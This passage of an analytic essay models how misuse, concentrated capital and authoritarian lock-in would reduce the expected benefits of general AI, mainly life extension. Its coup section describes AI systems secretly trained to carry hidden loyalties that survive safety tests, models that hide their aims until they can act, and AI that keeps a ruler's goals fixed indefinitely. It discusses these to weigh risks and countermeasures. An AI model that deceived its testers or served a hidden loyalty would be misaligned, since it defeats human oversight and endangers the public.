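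The increase of 1.2 percentage points adds at least 1,200 expected deaths a year, about as many as now occur worldwide in ten minutes. This is a minimum because it is based on 100,000 deaths per epidemic, the smallest number that counts.

*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses historical cases and expert estimates to model attacks by people acting alone. If AI enabled another 10% of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering to make a pathogen as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan attacks, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, adding 12,000 expected deaths a year. Those figures imply that the average epidemic of this kind would kill about 1.4 million people.

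Worldwide, 12,000 people now die in less than two hours. Even if that many extra deaths occurred every year for the rest of everyone's life, the discount would be only about 0.2% in the 1,400-year case. An increase of 1.2 percentage points would produce 10 million expected deaths a year only if the average epidemic killed more than 800 million people. Large discounts for misuse therefore depend on rare attacks far deadlier than the ones in these forecasts.

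Neither forecast is about general AI. The specialists were thinking of language models with particular abilities, and some of that added risk would exist even if nobody built anything more capable. The model of lone attackers leaves out states and organised groups, which have more money and can recruit experts. A much more capable system might also help an attacker make something far worse than influenza. The figures could easily be too low for general AI, but nobody has a good basis for saying by how much.

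### Attacks on software

The same spread of ability is easier to observe in hacking. Anthropic found criminals, activists and one espionage operation attacking many victims at once, in campaigns that would have needed large skilled teams a year earlier. In one theft, AI agents did nearly all the work of taking data from roughly 200 organisations. None of the hacking cases Anthropic found involved its most capable models.

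Those models can do considerably more. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, calls the model the company's first to reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. OpenAI applies that label to a model that can, without human help, find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards before the release.

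These campaigns led to theft, extortion and spying. To kill on the scale in the table, a software attack would probably have to shut down power, water or hospitals across whole countries for weeks. That is conceivable, but an engineered plague would reach the same death toll more directly, because it can spread by itself.

Software, unlike biology, has a running count of weaknesses and attacks. Google Threat Intelligence Group, in *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), finds that AI is measurably changing the pace at which flaws are discovered and exploited. Newly disclosed flaws rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,477 in July, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026). The number that attackers exploited rose from an average of 10.5 a month in 2025 to 18 a month in 2026.

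The security firm VulnCheck, which keeps a broader list of exploited flaws, found a smaller increase. Published flaws rose by 45% in the first half of 2026 while exploited ones rose by 10%, according to the Russian article *ИИ выявляет в два раза больше уязвимостей в ПО* (2026). The share of flaws that attackers exploited was 1.4%, down from a peak of 2.7% in late 2023. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* reports a similar share for flaws found by AI, of which attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061, or 1.3%.

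A low share of exploited flaws is only partly reassuring. If the number of flaws doubles and the share stays the same, attackers exploit twice as many. Recent flaws have also had less time to attract attackers. But VulnCheck attributes much of the surge to software makers getting better at finding mistakes in their own products. A flaw that the maker fixes before announcing it adds to the total but gives attackers little to use against anyone who installs the fix. So far, attacks have grown more slowly than discoveries, though Google's and VulnCheck's figures differ on how much more slowly.

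### Can defenders keep up?

People who expect AI to reduce these dangers point out that defenders could also use it to design vaccines, notice outbreaks sooner and repair software. VulnCheck researcher Patrick Garrity thinks the evidence so far favours defenders. Mozilla has used successive Claude models to strengthen its Firefox browser, and its engineer Brian Grinstead says each round left "fewer, subtler bugs to find" (Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026)). But he also says Mythos 5.2 found bugs at roughly twice the rate of its predecessor. Even after defenders fix every flaw that one model can find, the next model may find many more.

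Finding a software flaw protects users only after someone fixes it and they install the fix. By mid-2026, Anthropic had reported more than 23,000 findings from Project Glasswing, its effort to find flaws in other people's software, but only 126 had led to entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Catalogue entries are an imperfect measure of repairs, since some findings are false alarms and developers can fix others without an entry. Even so, the gap suggests that checking and fixing flaws takes far longer than finding them.

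Publishing a repair can also help attackers by revealing where the weakness was. Google attributes most of the growth in exploitation to flaws that were already public, and suspects that AI tools may be helping attackers study the repairs. One group exploited an AI-discovered flaw within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups followed within a week. VulnCheck found that the median time from publication to first known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. Anyone who installs updates within a few days is safe from most such attacks, but an organisation that takes three months is now exposed to more than half of them.

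AI helps software defenders overall if it speeds up making and installing fixes at least as much as it speeds up attacks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* leaves open whether attackers or defenders will gain more. Its evidence ends in late 2025, and later figures modestly favour defenders who act quickly.

Biological defences take much longer to deploy than software repairs. A software company can send a repair around the world in minutes, but a vaccine has to go through trials and manufacture before billions of people can receive it. AI clearly helps with designing defences. In an exercise for Anthropic's September system card, teams of biologists used Mythos 5.1 to help plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Graders could not reliably tell the plans of plant-disease specialists from those of other biologists, and seven of the nine participants thought the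 task impossible without the model.

But design is only part of the wait for a vaccine. If an outbreak started with 100 infections and doubled every week, and a vaccine took two weeks to design and 20 weeks to test, make and distribute, there would be more than 400 million infections by the time the vaccine was distributed, assuming nothing else slowed the spread. Instant design would reduce that to about 100 million, a huge improvement but still a catastrophe. Halving the 20 weeks would leave about 400,000 infections with the original design time, and about 100,000 with instant design.

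General AI might shorten those later stages too, especially if it could run factories and laboratories. Some defences could also be in place before an attack, such as checks on the sale of dangerous materials, constant monitoring for new diseases and stocks of protective equipment. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists tilting the balance in biology "toward defence across the supply chain" as a goal, but researchers still have most of that work to do.

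Developers can give defenders a head start by restricting who may use their strongest models. Anthropic offers Mythos to vetted organisations and a more restricted version, Fable, to everyone else. This head start lasts until attackers can steal, download or trick their way into a system of similar ability. A few months may be enough for a browser maker to repair the worst flaws, but building vaccine factories for the whole world takes far longer.

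## If a few people own the gains, how much reaches everyone else?

Most people could miss out on the benefits of general AI even if no one attacks them. If machines take over the work people are now paid to do, the income from that work will go to whoever owns the machines, and people who own nothing may be unable to afford the cures AI helps develop.

### From wages to profits

Wages spread income fairly widely because each person has only one brain to hire out, as Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) note in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*. But capital (machines, buildings, software and the companies that own them) can accumulate in a few hands and pass to heirs. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution,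 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for publicly traded shares.

Those figures come from *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025), an essay that started much of the recent argument among economists. Trammell and Patel think that accumulating capital has usually limited the return on it, because capital has needed workers to use it. As owners bought more hammers, for example, each hammer earned them less, while the workers who could swing them earned more. Robots that need no operator would remove this limit, so owners could keep adding them without much loss of return. Capital's share of income, historically between 20% and 40% in rich countries, would then rise towards 100%.

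Even if everyone then saved at the same rate and earned the same return, Trammell and Patel suggest that the Gini coefficient for income might settle around 0.95. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. If the rich went on saving more than the poor and finding better investments, as they have in the past, the gap would keep widening.

In Restrepo's model in *We Won't be Missed* (2025), labour's share of income also falls to zero. He separates the tasks that growth depends on from those it could do without. As computing power expands, machines take over all the essential tasks, though people may keep some of the others. Wages settle at the cost of the computing power that could replace the worker. Fortune (2026) points out that wages would then stop rising with the economy.

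Wages can rise even as labour's share of income shrinks to almost nothing. If output grew a hundredfold while labour's share fell from 60% to 1%, workers' total earnings would rise by two-thirds. Workers would be very poor compared with the owners, but they could buy more than they can now, unless the price of something they need, such as land or energy, rose faster than their earnings.

The critics mostly dispute that capital would end up with all income. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht (2026) accepts that capital's share could rise to 60% or 70%, but argues that reaching 100% takes much stronger assumptions. Either machines must replace people perfectly in every task, or capital must keep growing without limit because its return never drops below what savers demand. He doubts the return would stay that high, because better machines make older ones obsolete, and investors have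 to recover that loss. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) keeps Restrepo's framework but makes physical work expensive to automate. People then keep some of that work for a long time, or indefinitely if computing power has an upper limit.

Wages also depend on how fast automation proceeds relative to the accumulation of capital, according to the model in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024). In that model, if automation is fast enough, wages stop growing and labour's share of income falls to zero. If it is somewhat slower, wages keep growing exponentially.

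Past data cannot settle the argument. Labour's share of American income fell from 58% in 1980 to 51.4% in the third quarter of 2025, while the share of profits rose from 7% to 11.7%, according to Wall Street Journal figures quoted in Dissident Voice's *Mr. Ip and the Wall Street Journal Discover Wealth Inequality* (2026). On a different measure, *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes labour's share as stable at around 60% for over a century. In *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor’s Share of Income*, Long (2026), of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, advises governments not to change their taxes in anticipation of a fall. These figures describe economies in which machines still needed people. General AI could by definition do almost all intellectual work, so the case for a large shift of income towards capital is strong,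 even if Albrecht is right that capital's share would stop short of 100%.

The shift could be harder on poor countries than on poor people in rich ones. For about 75 years the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest, because they had plenty of labour that imported equipment could make more productive. Trammell and Patel expect this catch-up growth to slow or stop once machines can replace the labour. Natural resources would not make up the difference, since they earn only about 5% of the world's income and foreigners own many of the resources in poor countries. A government can tax AI companies at home and give the money to its citizens, but a country with no such companies has much less to tax.

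### Losing the power to bargain

Kulveit and colleagues focus more on why governments and companies treat people well at all than on incomes. Voting and consumer choice are part of the reason, but states have also needed people to work, pay taxes and fight, and companies have needed workers and customers. States invested in schools and extended political rights partly because they wanted skilled workers and willing soldiers. A state funded by taxes from AI companies would lose much less by neglecting its citizens.

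The process could feed on itself. Companies that profit from replacing people would have more money to spend on influencing politics, and could use it to block rules that protect human work. Firms and officials who held back would lose out to those who didn't. Nobody has to plan any of this, and every AI involved might do exactly what its owner wants. (Someone who uses AI to seize political power is a separate danger.)

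Kulveit and colleagues describe two versions of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable through ownership or public payments but have less and less say over the economy. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many people cannot afford necessities, even though entertainment is almost free.

Absolute disempowerment would take away the long life. The milder version could take it away later, because people who had lost their influence could not get the treatments back if somebody stopped providing them. Even a small yearly chance of that adds up over 1,400 years. If each year there is a 0.1% chance that treatment ends permanently and people go back to having 40 years left, average remaining life falls from 1,400 years to about 607. That is a loss of 58% of the 1,360 years the treatments would have added.

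Trammell and Patel are more hopeful about politics. They argue that people can get power from their ability to disrupt an economy as well as from being needed to run it. In a democracy, redistribution might even become easier, since high taxes would no longer discourage hard work. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming that AI progresses without interruption while people steadily lose influence. If progress stalled, people would have time to respond.

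Every state so far has needed its people's work, so there is little direct evidence on either side. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that the importance of this dependence is hard to see because it has never been absent. They make a good case that one protection would weaken, but it is much less clear how much the remaining protections could do without it.

### Medicine can spread further than money

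People with no job and no shares could still receive a cure if it were cheap enough. Once researchers know how to make a drug, others can copy the recipe for almost nothing. The remaining costs are factories, clinics and whatever any patent holder charges.

HIV treatment shows how far a drug can spread and how long that can take. From 1996, combinations of drugs made HIV a manageable condition instead of a fatal one for patients who could get them, but they cost more than $10,000 a year. In 2001 the Indian manufacturer Cipla offered a combination for $350 a year. At the end of 2002, the World Health Organization estimated that about 50,000 of the more than four million people in Africa who needed the drugs were receiving them. The standard treatment now costs less than $45 a year.

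More than ten million people in sub-Saharan Africa died of AIDS in the decade after the drugs appeared. Cheaper drugs alone would not have saved all of them, because many did not know they were infected or had no clinic nearby. Chigwedere and colleagues (2008), in *Estimating the Lost Benefits of Antiretroviral Drug Use in South Africa*, compared the treatment South Africa provided between 2000 and 2005 with what it could feasibly have provided, and attributed more than 330,000 deaths to the difference. Prices were falling by then, but President Thabo Mbeki doubted that HIV caused AIDS, and his government held the drugs back.

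Most patients did eventually get treatment. By the end of 2024, 31.6 million of the 40.8 million people with HIV were receiving it, according to the United Nations' AIDS programme.

Covid-19 vaccines spread much faster, though still unequally. *Global Impact of the First Year of COVID-19 Vaccination* (Watson et al., 2022) estimated that the vaccines prevented 19.8 million deaths in their first year. It also estimated that about 600,000 more people would have lived if every country had met the World Health Organization's target of vaccinating 40% of its population by the end of 2021. *Retrospectively Modeling the Effects of Increased Global Vaccine Sharing on the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Moore et al., 2022) estimated that full sharing of doses would have prevented 1.3 million deaths by the end of that year. All of these deaths came after the vaccines had been invented, so the problem was distribution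 rather than the speed of invention.

Together, the two studies suggest that very roughly 3% to 6% of the people whom the vaccines could have saved died because access was unequal. The share is low partly because Covid mostly kills old people and poor countries have young populations. HIV killed young adults, and the toll of unequal access was far higher.

Late treatment leads to a much smaller discount than no treatment. If half the world got the new medicine ten years after the other half, about 7% of the people waiting would die before getting it, at today's death rate, and the discount in the 1,400-year case would be about 4%. If that half never got it, the discount would be 50%. The history of HIV drugs looks much more like a long, terrible delay than a permanent exclusion. It lends some support to Amodei's hope that about half of the health benefits could reach the poorest countries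 within five to ten years, although HIV drugs took longer.

General AI might produce treatments that are harder to share than HIV drugs, which became cheap because other companies could copy them and because governments and charities paid for many patients' treatment. A company whose AI designed a treatment for ageing could keep the method secret, and the treatment might involve repeated, personalised procedures instead of a pill.

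Access to the treatment would depend heavily on its price. At $45 a year, treating all 8.2 billion people would cost about $370 billion, less than half of 1% of the $81 trillion the world produced in 2017. At $10,000 a year, it would cost $82 trillion, slightly more than the world's entire output that year. An economy transformed by AI could afford far more, and AI might make the treatment itself cheaper. But for some time after the launch, people without capital might be able to get the treatment only if it were cheap.

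### A long life for some

Suppose that the treatments reach a share s of people, who then live another 1,400 years, while everyone else lives another 40. Average remaining life is

40 + 1,360 × s

and the discount is 1 − s. The highest risk of universal death that the average can justify, in a choice between launching now and never launching, is

1 − 40/(40 + 1,360 × s)

The table also gives the result for a treatment that brings 120 years instead of 1,400.

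| Share of people reached | Average remaining life, if treatment brings 1,400 years | Highest acceptable risk, if it brings 1,400 years | Highest acceptable risk, if it brings 120 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,400 years | 97% | 67% |
| 50% | 720 years | 94% | 50% |
| 10% | 176 years | 77% | 17% |
| 5% | 108 years | 63% | 9% |
| 1% | 54 years | 25% | 2% |
| 0.1% | 41 years | 3% | 0.2% |

When a 1,400-year life is at stake, most of the drop in the acceptable risk comes after reach falls below 10%, but it comes much sooner when only 120 years are at stake.

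These risks are acceptable only on average, because people who are certain to be left out have no reason to accept any. If 49% of people were going to be treated and everyone knew who they were, a 94% risk of killing everyone would be acceptable on average, but the other 51% would reject any risk if they voted for their own survival. If everyone instead had the same 49% chance of being treated, each person could accept the 94% risk by the same calculation.

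At present people are somewhere between those two positions. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, argue that nobody yet knows who will build advanced AI, or where, so most people have a reason to agree in advance to share the gains, much as they might buy insurance. That reason presumably weakens as the likely winners become easier to identify, and a shareholder in a leading AI company already has much better odds of gaining than a farmer in Malawi.

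Reach is uncertain, so the discount depends on its expected value. If there is a 90% chance that everyone benefits and a 10% chance that only 1% of people do, expected reach is about 90% and the discount is about 10%. In the earlier example with a 20% misalignment risk, captured gains would change the launch date only if expected reach were below about 5%, which means it would have to be almost certain that almost everyone is excluded. With a time discount rate of 3%, captured gains would change the date if expected reach were below about 80%.

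### Chances for everyone or certainty for a few

A 3% chance of a long life for everybody has the same average as a certain long life for 3% of people, so a reader objected that Bostrom's simple model would allow somebody to kill the other 97%. The reader added that anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should prefer the certain killing of 97% to a 97% chance of killing everyone, because the survivors could have children. But the killing is plainly monstrous, so the gamble, which is worse, cannot be acceptable either. The same reasoning applies to the models that choose a launch date. If misalignment risk starts at 50% and falls 5% a year, the best launch date in the model comes when the risk is still about 32%, which counts the same as killing 32% of people outright.

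Bostrom replied that the simple model ignores distribution and the possibility that extra years become less valuable as life gets longer. He added that killing people might differ morally from allowing technology to progress, even if the expected results were the same.

The distinction between killing and allowing is a fair answer to the reader's example, but it doesn't help with captured gains, where the owners kill nobody and keep the treatments for themselves. His point that some people object to unequal outcomes even when the chances were equal does apply there. Someone who holds that view should think it worse for 5% of people to live 1,400 years while the rest don't than for everyone to have the same 5% chance. On that view, the discount understates the loss from captured gains.

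One of Bostrom's later models lets extra years count for less, using a value from health economics. Applied directly to years of life, this value makes 1,400 years worth about 14 times as much as 40, instead of 35 times. If the gains reach 5% of people, the highest acceptable risk falls from 63% to 39%, and if they reach 1%, it falls from 25% to 11%. But the model still treats a 5% chance of a very long life for everyone as equal to a guaranteed very long life for 5% of people.

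Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn also make a fairness argument that does not depend on averages. A girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI would share the risk from superintelligence, so they argue that fairness requires that she also share the benefits if the launch goes well.

### Who has promised to share?

So far the most prominent promises are personal. Angelo (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort* that Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Amodei says he is somewhat uncomfortable that power in the industry has become concentrated "almost overnight, almost by accident". The pledge covers a great deal of money, but it is a promise by seven people, and the public has no vote on where the money goes.

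A windfall clause would commit a company to share exceptional profits. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, classify these clauses as voluntary commitments. A company that expects to earn such profits has a reason not to sign. If it did sign, the strength of the commitment would depend on the contract and who could enforce it.

Governments can compel owners to share the gains, but many now rely on taxing labour. Korinek and Lockwood show that the most a government can raise this way, as a share of output, approaches zero as capital's share of income approaches 100%. They propose relying first on taxes on consumption and later, if AI systems absorbed much of the economy's output themselves, taxing the capital those systems held. In a simple version of their model, the best yearly rate for that capital tax equals people's time discount rate, or about 4%.

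Korinek and Lockwood also consider ways to spread ownership before the gains arrive. A sovereign wealth fund would hold shares in AI companies for the public, while universal basic capital would give each person shares of their own. Both would pay out more if AI turned out to be more profitable. A later government could change the law that protects the fund. Personal shares might be harder for a government to take back, but their owners could sell them and spend the money. For this reason, Trammell and Patel raise the possibility of a legal limit on spending.

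Growiec and colleagues favour either universal basic capital or a basic income funded by taxing capital. Trammell and Patel want a steeply progressive global tax on capital. Albrecht objects that as long as production still depends on workers, a tax that discourages investment will also hold down their wages. His objection is strongest during the transition, while Trammell and Patel focus mainly on what comes after.

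Investors can also easily escape a capital tax that only one country imposes. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries, and one of them raises its tax. If capital earns 5% a year and the investor puts all new investment in the other country, it will take about a decade for that country to have twice as much of the investor's capital as the first. If capital earns 100% a year, as it might in an economy where robots build robots, it will take one year. Trammell and Patel therefore think a capital tax needs international agreement. They expect agreement to become harder to reach, because a country that attracted enough capital could outgrow everyone who wanted to punish it.

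Whoever had to provide for everyone else might need to give up only a small share of their income. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn calculate that if the world economy grew to between 50 and 75 times its 2017 size, 5% of its output could give everyone $40,000 a year. They also imagine a single state so rich that 0.1% of its output could give everyone in the world an excellent quality of life. Whether that state gave anything would then matter much more than whether it gave 0.1% or 10%. According to the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, the main donor governments gave about a third of 1% of their national income in aid in 2024. No treaty obliges them to keep doing so, and several have since made deep cuts.

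## What would permanent authoritarian rule do to the benefits?

Voters can dismiss a government that withholds medicine, and soldiers can refuse to fire on protesters. A ruler with enough AI systems might not need the voters' taxes or the soldiers' obedience. If that rule also became too secure to end (authoritarian lock-in), everyone else would get the benefits of aligned AI only on the ruler's terms.

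According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* names four tools that an authoritarian ruler could use: swarms of autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, propaganda tailored to each person over years, and strategic advice. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes him as writing, "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me."

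### Seizing power with AI

Staging a coup has always taken many people, any of whom might refuse. Coups are very rare in mature democracies because soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes three ways in which AI more capable than human experts could remove this obstacle.

A leader could replace people with AI systems that obey only the leader. For example, an army facing a crisis might rush to buy robot soldiers. If the makers train them to follow both the law and the head of state but never settle which comes first, the robots might carry out an illegal order that human soldiers would have refused. Replacing part of the army could be enough, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept other forces from stepping in.

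An AI system could also have a hidden loyalty. If a company had replaced its researchers with obedient AI systems, its head could order those systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to one person. Each generation could pass that loyalty on, until the company's systems had passed all of an army's safety tests and were running its drones. Researchers have already built simple models that hide their aims until they can act on them. Forethought considers this deception easy to detect at present, and detection will probably improve. But inspectors would struggle to find a hidden loyalty if the company had much stronger AI than they did.

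A few people could keep the strongest systems to themselves. They might use them to hack an army's robots, design weapons in secret, or plan an ordinary political takeover too well for their opponents to resist. Restricting access, as Anthropic does with Mythos, makes misuse harder but leaves more power with the people who control the system.

These routes can reinforce one another. Someone with exclusive access to the best AI could more easily make other systems secretly loyal to them, and those systems could then give rivals bad advice. None of this requires the AI to disobey its developers. Progress on alignment may even make a coup more tempting, because plotters would have less reason to fear that the AI would turn on them.

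Forethought thinks that countermeasures could make the risk very low. They include training AI to refuse to help with coups, checking it for hidden loyalties, and buying military systems from several suppliers. Some of these could shift power instead of spreading it. For example, Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, said in an interview with Qureshi that preventing hidden loyalties would also remove a check on governments, because a well-meaning company might use them to switch off systems that a government was using to seize power.

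### Losing power without a coup

Hadshar thinks gradual change could be just as dangerous. She imagines a United States that still holds elections, but where party insiders choose the candidates with help from biased AI systems run by large technology companies. Most people have no job, so they vote for whoever offers the best payments from the state. A small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment, and shapes what everybody else believes. Voters accept this because they are getting richer.

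*Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the career advice group 80,000 Hours, describes three causes of concentrated power that strengthen one another: deliberate seizures of power, the loss of economic leverage, and damage to people's ability to understand events. AI advisers might favour the companies that built them, for instance, or events might move too fast for anyone without the best AI to follow. The profile notes that experts disagree about which cause matters most.

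Almost everyone would lose power in such a world, including most people who have it now, so they have strong reasons to prevent it. Hadshar accepts that this is the best objection to her view. She replies that they may act too late, especially if a war or mass unemployment distracts them, and that high investment returns may make many of them less inclined to resist.

There is some evidence that AI can weaken political checks even in democracies. *Researchers Detail How AI Systems Can Enable Authoritarianism* (Bernard, 2026) describes a study by Sania, Ziosi and Barez of six systems that governments and companies had deployed in both democracies and autocracies. The systems were used for surveillance, predictive policing or manipulating information. The study examined how such systems can extend the reach of authoritarian practices, make them cheaper and obscure who is responsible. This is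 evidence about early steps toward authoritarian rule, and it doesn't show that such rule would become permanent.

The gradual version might barely change the result of Bostrom's calculation. If the oligarchs kept paying for everyone's treatment, people would live as long as in a democracy, and the model would show a loss only if their quality of life were lower.

### Why the rule might last

80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* attributes the fall of past totalitarian regimes to war, resistance at home or a change of leader. The economist Bryan Caplan, in a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), considers the change of leader the most important. Stalin and Mao starved millions of people and still ruled until they died. Their successors could have sustained the terror but relaxed it because they were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth.

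Caplan thinks those leaders lost faith partly because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime can avoid the comparison by closing its borders, as North Korea has, but then it falls behind its rivals. A totalitarian world government would have no rivals, so Caplan considers it the worst case. Hadshar adds that several powers might reach the same result by dividing the world between them, if AI could enforce the agreement forever.

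Caplan thinks better surveillance alone would do little to prolong a dictatorship. After Stalin, jailing a few thousand dissidents a year was enough to keep the Soviet public afraid, and the real threat came from hidden sceptics inside the party. But AI could watch officials too. China's Zero Trust system compared more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism, according to *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (2026). Local governments began to abandon it in 2019 under pressure from the bureaucrats it monitored. The system could evidently find disloyal officials, but officials still had enough power to get rid of it. They would have less power if AI could do their jobs.

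Life extension could remove the problem of succession altogether. Caplan thinks Stalin and Mao would probably still be in power if medicine had kept them in peak condition. The medicine that makes up most of Bostrom's benefit would therefore also close off one of the main ways tyrannies end. Even so, Caplan calls it "madness" to make everyone die of old age to avert a small risk from a distant secret police.

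A ruler who died could leave an AI in charge. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), explain how it could keep the same goals. A person's values change with age and differ from those of their heirs, but an AI could store many digital copies of its goals, compare them and correct any that had changed. They argue that an institution built this way could pursue almost any goal for millions of years, and perhaps trillions, if it started with enough power to defend itself against everyone else. They show that lock-in may be technically possible, but not that anyone would achieve it.

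There are several reasons to doubt that anyone would establish permanent authoritarian rule. *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen* points out that AI systems need engineers, so a dictator who replaced the police with AI would depend on a new group that might be disloyal. General AI could by definition do the engineers' intellectual work, but the dictator would have to stay in power during the years before it did. New technology may also help the opposition, as photocopiers and fax machines did in the Soviet bloc. Caplan himself doubted that any country could monopolise a breakthrough in AI for long enough to subjugate the rest. Forethought disagrees because it thinks AI that can improve itself might give one project an overwhelming lead.

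Even an ageless ruler could be overthrown. If rivals, rebels and accidents together had a 1% chance of ending the regime each year, it would last a century on average. To last 1,400 years on average, it would have to keep that chance to 0.07%, and no government has lasted long enough to show that this is possible. Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that AI could make societies stable for billions of years, calls his own discussion of the idea "pretty hand-wavy" in *Weak point in “most important century”: lock-in*. There is a fairly strong case that a regime could last far longer than any before it, but the claim that one could last forever depends on technology that nobody has tested.

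### Would a dictator share the medicine?

Democracies seem to keep people somewhat healthier than autocracies do. *The Relationships between Democratic Experience, Adult Health, and Cause-Specific Mortality* (Bollyky and colleagues, 2019) covered 170 countries from 1980 to 2016. Ten years after a country became a democracy, its life expectancy at age 15, excluding deaths from HIV, had improved by 3% on average. The link between democracy and health was strongest for conditions such as heart disease, which need lasting investment in health care and attract little foreign aid.

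Kudamatsu (2012), in *Has Democratization Reduced Infant Mortality in Sub-Saharan Africa?*, compared babies born to the same mother before and after her country became a democracy. Infant mortality fell by 1.2 percentage points, or about 12%. But Ross (2006), in *Is Democracy Good for the Poor?*, found that democracy had little or no effect on infant and child deaths worldwide. He argued that earlier studies had left out many autocracies with good health records because the data were missing. He found that democracies spent more on health, but the money seemed to help mainly people with middle and high incomes.

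Individual countries show that the connection between type of government and death rates is loose. Mao's Great Leap Forward starved about 30 million people to death, and officials who might have warned of the famine were afraid to. Yet democratic India had a higher death rate than China in ordinary years, and Drèze and Sen estimated in *Hunger and Public Action* (1989) that this difference caused more deaths every eight years than China's famine had. The South African government that held back HIV drugs had won free elections. Life expectancy is about 73 in North Korea, close to the world average, and about 84 in South Korea, according to United Nations estimates, though the North Korean figure is uncertain because the country is so closed.

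An 11-year gap is a terrible loss, but it is tiny compared with the difference between 40 years of life and 1,400. People would still live most of the 1,400 years under a dictatorship that ran its hospitals as badly as past ones have, but if it reserved the treatment for loyal supporters, everyone else would lose those extra years.

History is a poor guide to whether an autocrat would provide medical treatment, because past autocrats needed healthy workers and soldiers, and a ruler with an AI workforce might not. On the other hand, treatment might cost such a ruler almost nothing. 80,000 Hours also suggests that leaders who were certain to keep power would have less reason to censor and torture people, although spite and fanaticism could still lead them to do so.

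### Fourteen centuries under a dictator

Suppose that the ruler supplies the treatment but makes life worse. Let u be the quality of a year under the regime, where a year of present life counts as 1. A person who lives 1,400 such years has a life worth 1,400 × u ordinary years. That is better than 40 years of present life whenever

u > 40/1,400

or about 3%. At that threshold, 35 years under the dictator count for as much as one year now, and Bostrom's model still treats the dictatorship as no worse than a world without general AI.

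| Quality of a year under the regime | Discount at a 10% chance of permanent rule, if treatment brings 1,400 years | Discount at a 10% chance, if it brings 120 years |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of present life | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| 50% | 5.1% | 7.5% |
| 10% | 9.3% | 13.5% |
| Worth nothing | 10.3% | 15% |
| Slightly worse than nothing (−10%) | 11.3% | 16.5% |

The 3% figure comes entirely from the length of the life and doesn't measure how bad dictatorship is. If treatment brings 120 years, the threshold is 33%. With 1,400 years and a time discount rate of 3%, it is 56%. In Bostrom's variation where extra years gradually count for less, it is about 7%.

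The philosopher Roger Crisp, in *Mill on Utilitarianism* (1997), illustrates the problem with simply adding up years. A soul may live either as the composer Haydn, who died at 77, or as an oyster that feels only mild pleasure but can live for as long as the soul likes. If years add up, a long enough oyster life must be better. Many people would choose Haydn's life however long the oyster's was, and they would presumably also prefer 40 free years to 1,400 years barely worth living. By their values, the model greatly understates the harm of lock-in.

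The lack of democracy alone also doesn't justify a very low u. According to 80,000 Hours, almost six billion people already live in countries without free and fair elections, so "present life" is mostly life under such governments. A permanent dictatorship might be much worse, especially for people who had lost any hope of change, but an ordinary autocracy that supplied the treatment could leave most of u intact.

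If the ruler brainwashed people into contentment, u would be high for anyone who thinks welfare consists of feeling happy and low for anyone who thinks it depends on making one's own choices.

How long the regime lasts matters as much as what it does. The next table shows how much of the expected benefit is lost if the regime takes power at the launch. It uses Bostrom's model, extended with a constant yearly chance that the regime falls, after which every survivor gets the full benefits.

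| Average length of the rule | Ruler supplies the treatment, but life is worth nothing | Ruler withholds the treatment, but life is otherwise as now |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 1.4% | 33% |
| 100 years | 7% | 71% |
| 1,000 years | 43% | 96% |
| Forever | 103% | 100% |

If a regime makes life miserable for a century but allows medical treatment, someone with 1,400 years to live loses only about 7% of the benefit. If it withholds treatment for that century, the loss is ten times as large, because most people die before the regime falls. With actual death rates, the losses from the shorter regimes that withhold treatment would be smaller. Unless the regime lasts for many centuries, existing people lose far more under a ruler who withholds treatment than under one who allows it.

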